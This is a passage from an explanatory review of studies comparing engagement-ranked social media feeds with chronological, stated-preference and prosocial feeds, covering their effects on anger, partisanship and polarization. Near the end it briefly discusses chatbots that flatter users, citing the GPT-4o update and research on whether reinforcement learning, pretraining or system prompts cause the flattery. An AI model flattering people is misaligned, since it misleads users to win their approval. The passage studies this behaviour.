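| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets, but it would rank above only about 52% of them in how much readers wanted to see it. For political tweets, readers preferred the chronological selection. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so time spent did not match what readers said they wanted.

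In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a lot without making the feed more one-sided.

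The stated-preference feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Nobody used the feed, so the study doesn't show how people would behave if they had one like it for months.

Ranking by stated preferences doesn't always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which such ranking reduced users' exposure to their own racial or religious group. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which overlapped with an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. Their feeds contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide. This may differ from the Twitter result because of the participants or the pool of posts. Of those interviewed, 30% were political independents.

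### Changing people's feeds for weeks or months

Asking about single tweets can't show whether a feed has lasting effects. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023.

Among people using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on engagement or political views. Neither change affected party identification, life satisfaction or *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

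Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. In the group that switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts when they turn the algorithm off, so it still influences what appears in their chronological feed. The explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the algorithm before the experiment may, for other reasons, respond differently from those who had chosen the chronological feed. The comparison of followed accounts also covers only 556 people.

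Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the ranking of some participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 American election. Of the 9,386 participants, some kept the platforms' normal ranking and the others got one of five alternatives, such as favouring posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding news from reliable sources.

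Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap in feelings between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points, which would offset roughly two and a half years of growth at the recent average rate. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or views on partisan violence.

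The experiment shows that a feed can differ from engagement ranking without users spending much less time on it, at least on desktop computers. But its rankings promoted what researchers considered good for society, so it doesn't test what would happen if a feed followed users' stated wishes. The drop in positive experiences suggests that those wishes can conflict with the researchers' goals.

Other field experiments have also had mixed results. Stray and colleagues cite large studies on Facebook and Instagram in which a chronological feed, fewer reshares or fewer posts from like-minded sources had no effect on political attitudes. They also cite a ten-day experiment on X in which demoting polarising posts narrowed the gap between the parties by 2.1 points. In a two-month experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts reduced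 exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### Preferences, supply and other training

Engagement algorithms may just give people what they want. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, although researchers had once suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. A chronological feed is a useful comparison because it contains only accounts the user chose to follow. But the comparison can't rule out that people want the angriest posts from those accounts, so Milli and colleagues also asked users about each tweet.

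People's stated wishes can also mislead, because people may say they want worthier material than they would enjoy. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI, but the participants in their own study were least satisfied with the version that put accuracy first. Clicks and survey answers don't show whether someone will be glad of a reply a month later. A developer could ask users after a month, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

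For chatbots, other stages of training could also cause flattery. Williams and colleagues say it is still unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the pretraining text. Naveed and Fain found that a system prompt alone can greatly change the amount of flattery. A flattering reply is therefore weak evidence about the reward used to train the model. The experiment with simulated users avoids this problem because it compares the same model before and after training.

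The algorithm's effect on what people post is harder to isolate. If angry posts get more readers, people who want readers will write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing the two feeds at one moment would understate the algorithm's total effect. Randomly assigning individual users to different feeds doesn't solve this, because everyone still sees posts written for the platform's normal ranking. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because writers would have different incentives. Testing that would require changing the ranking for whole communities and comparing what their members then post.
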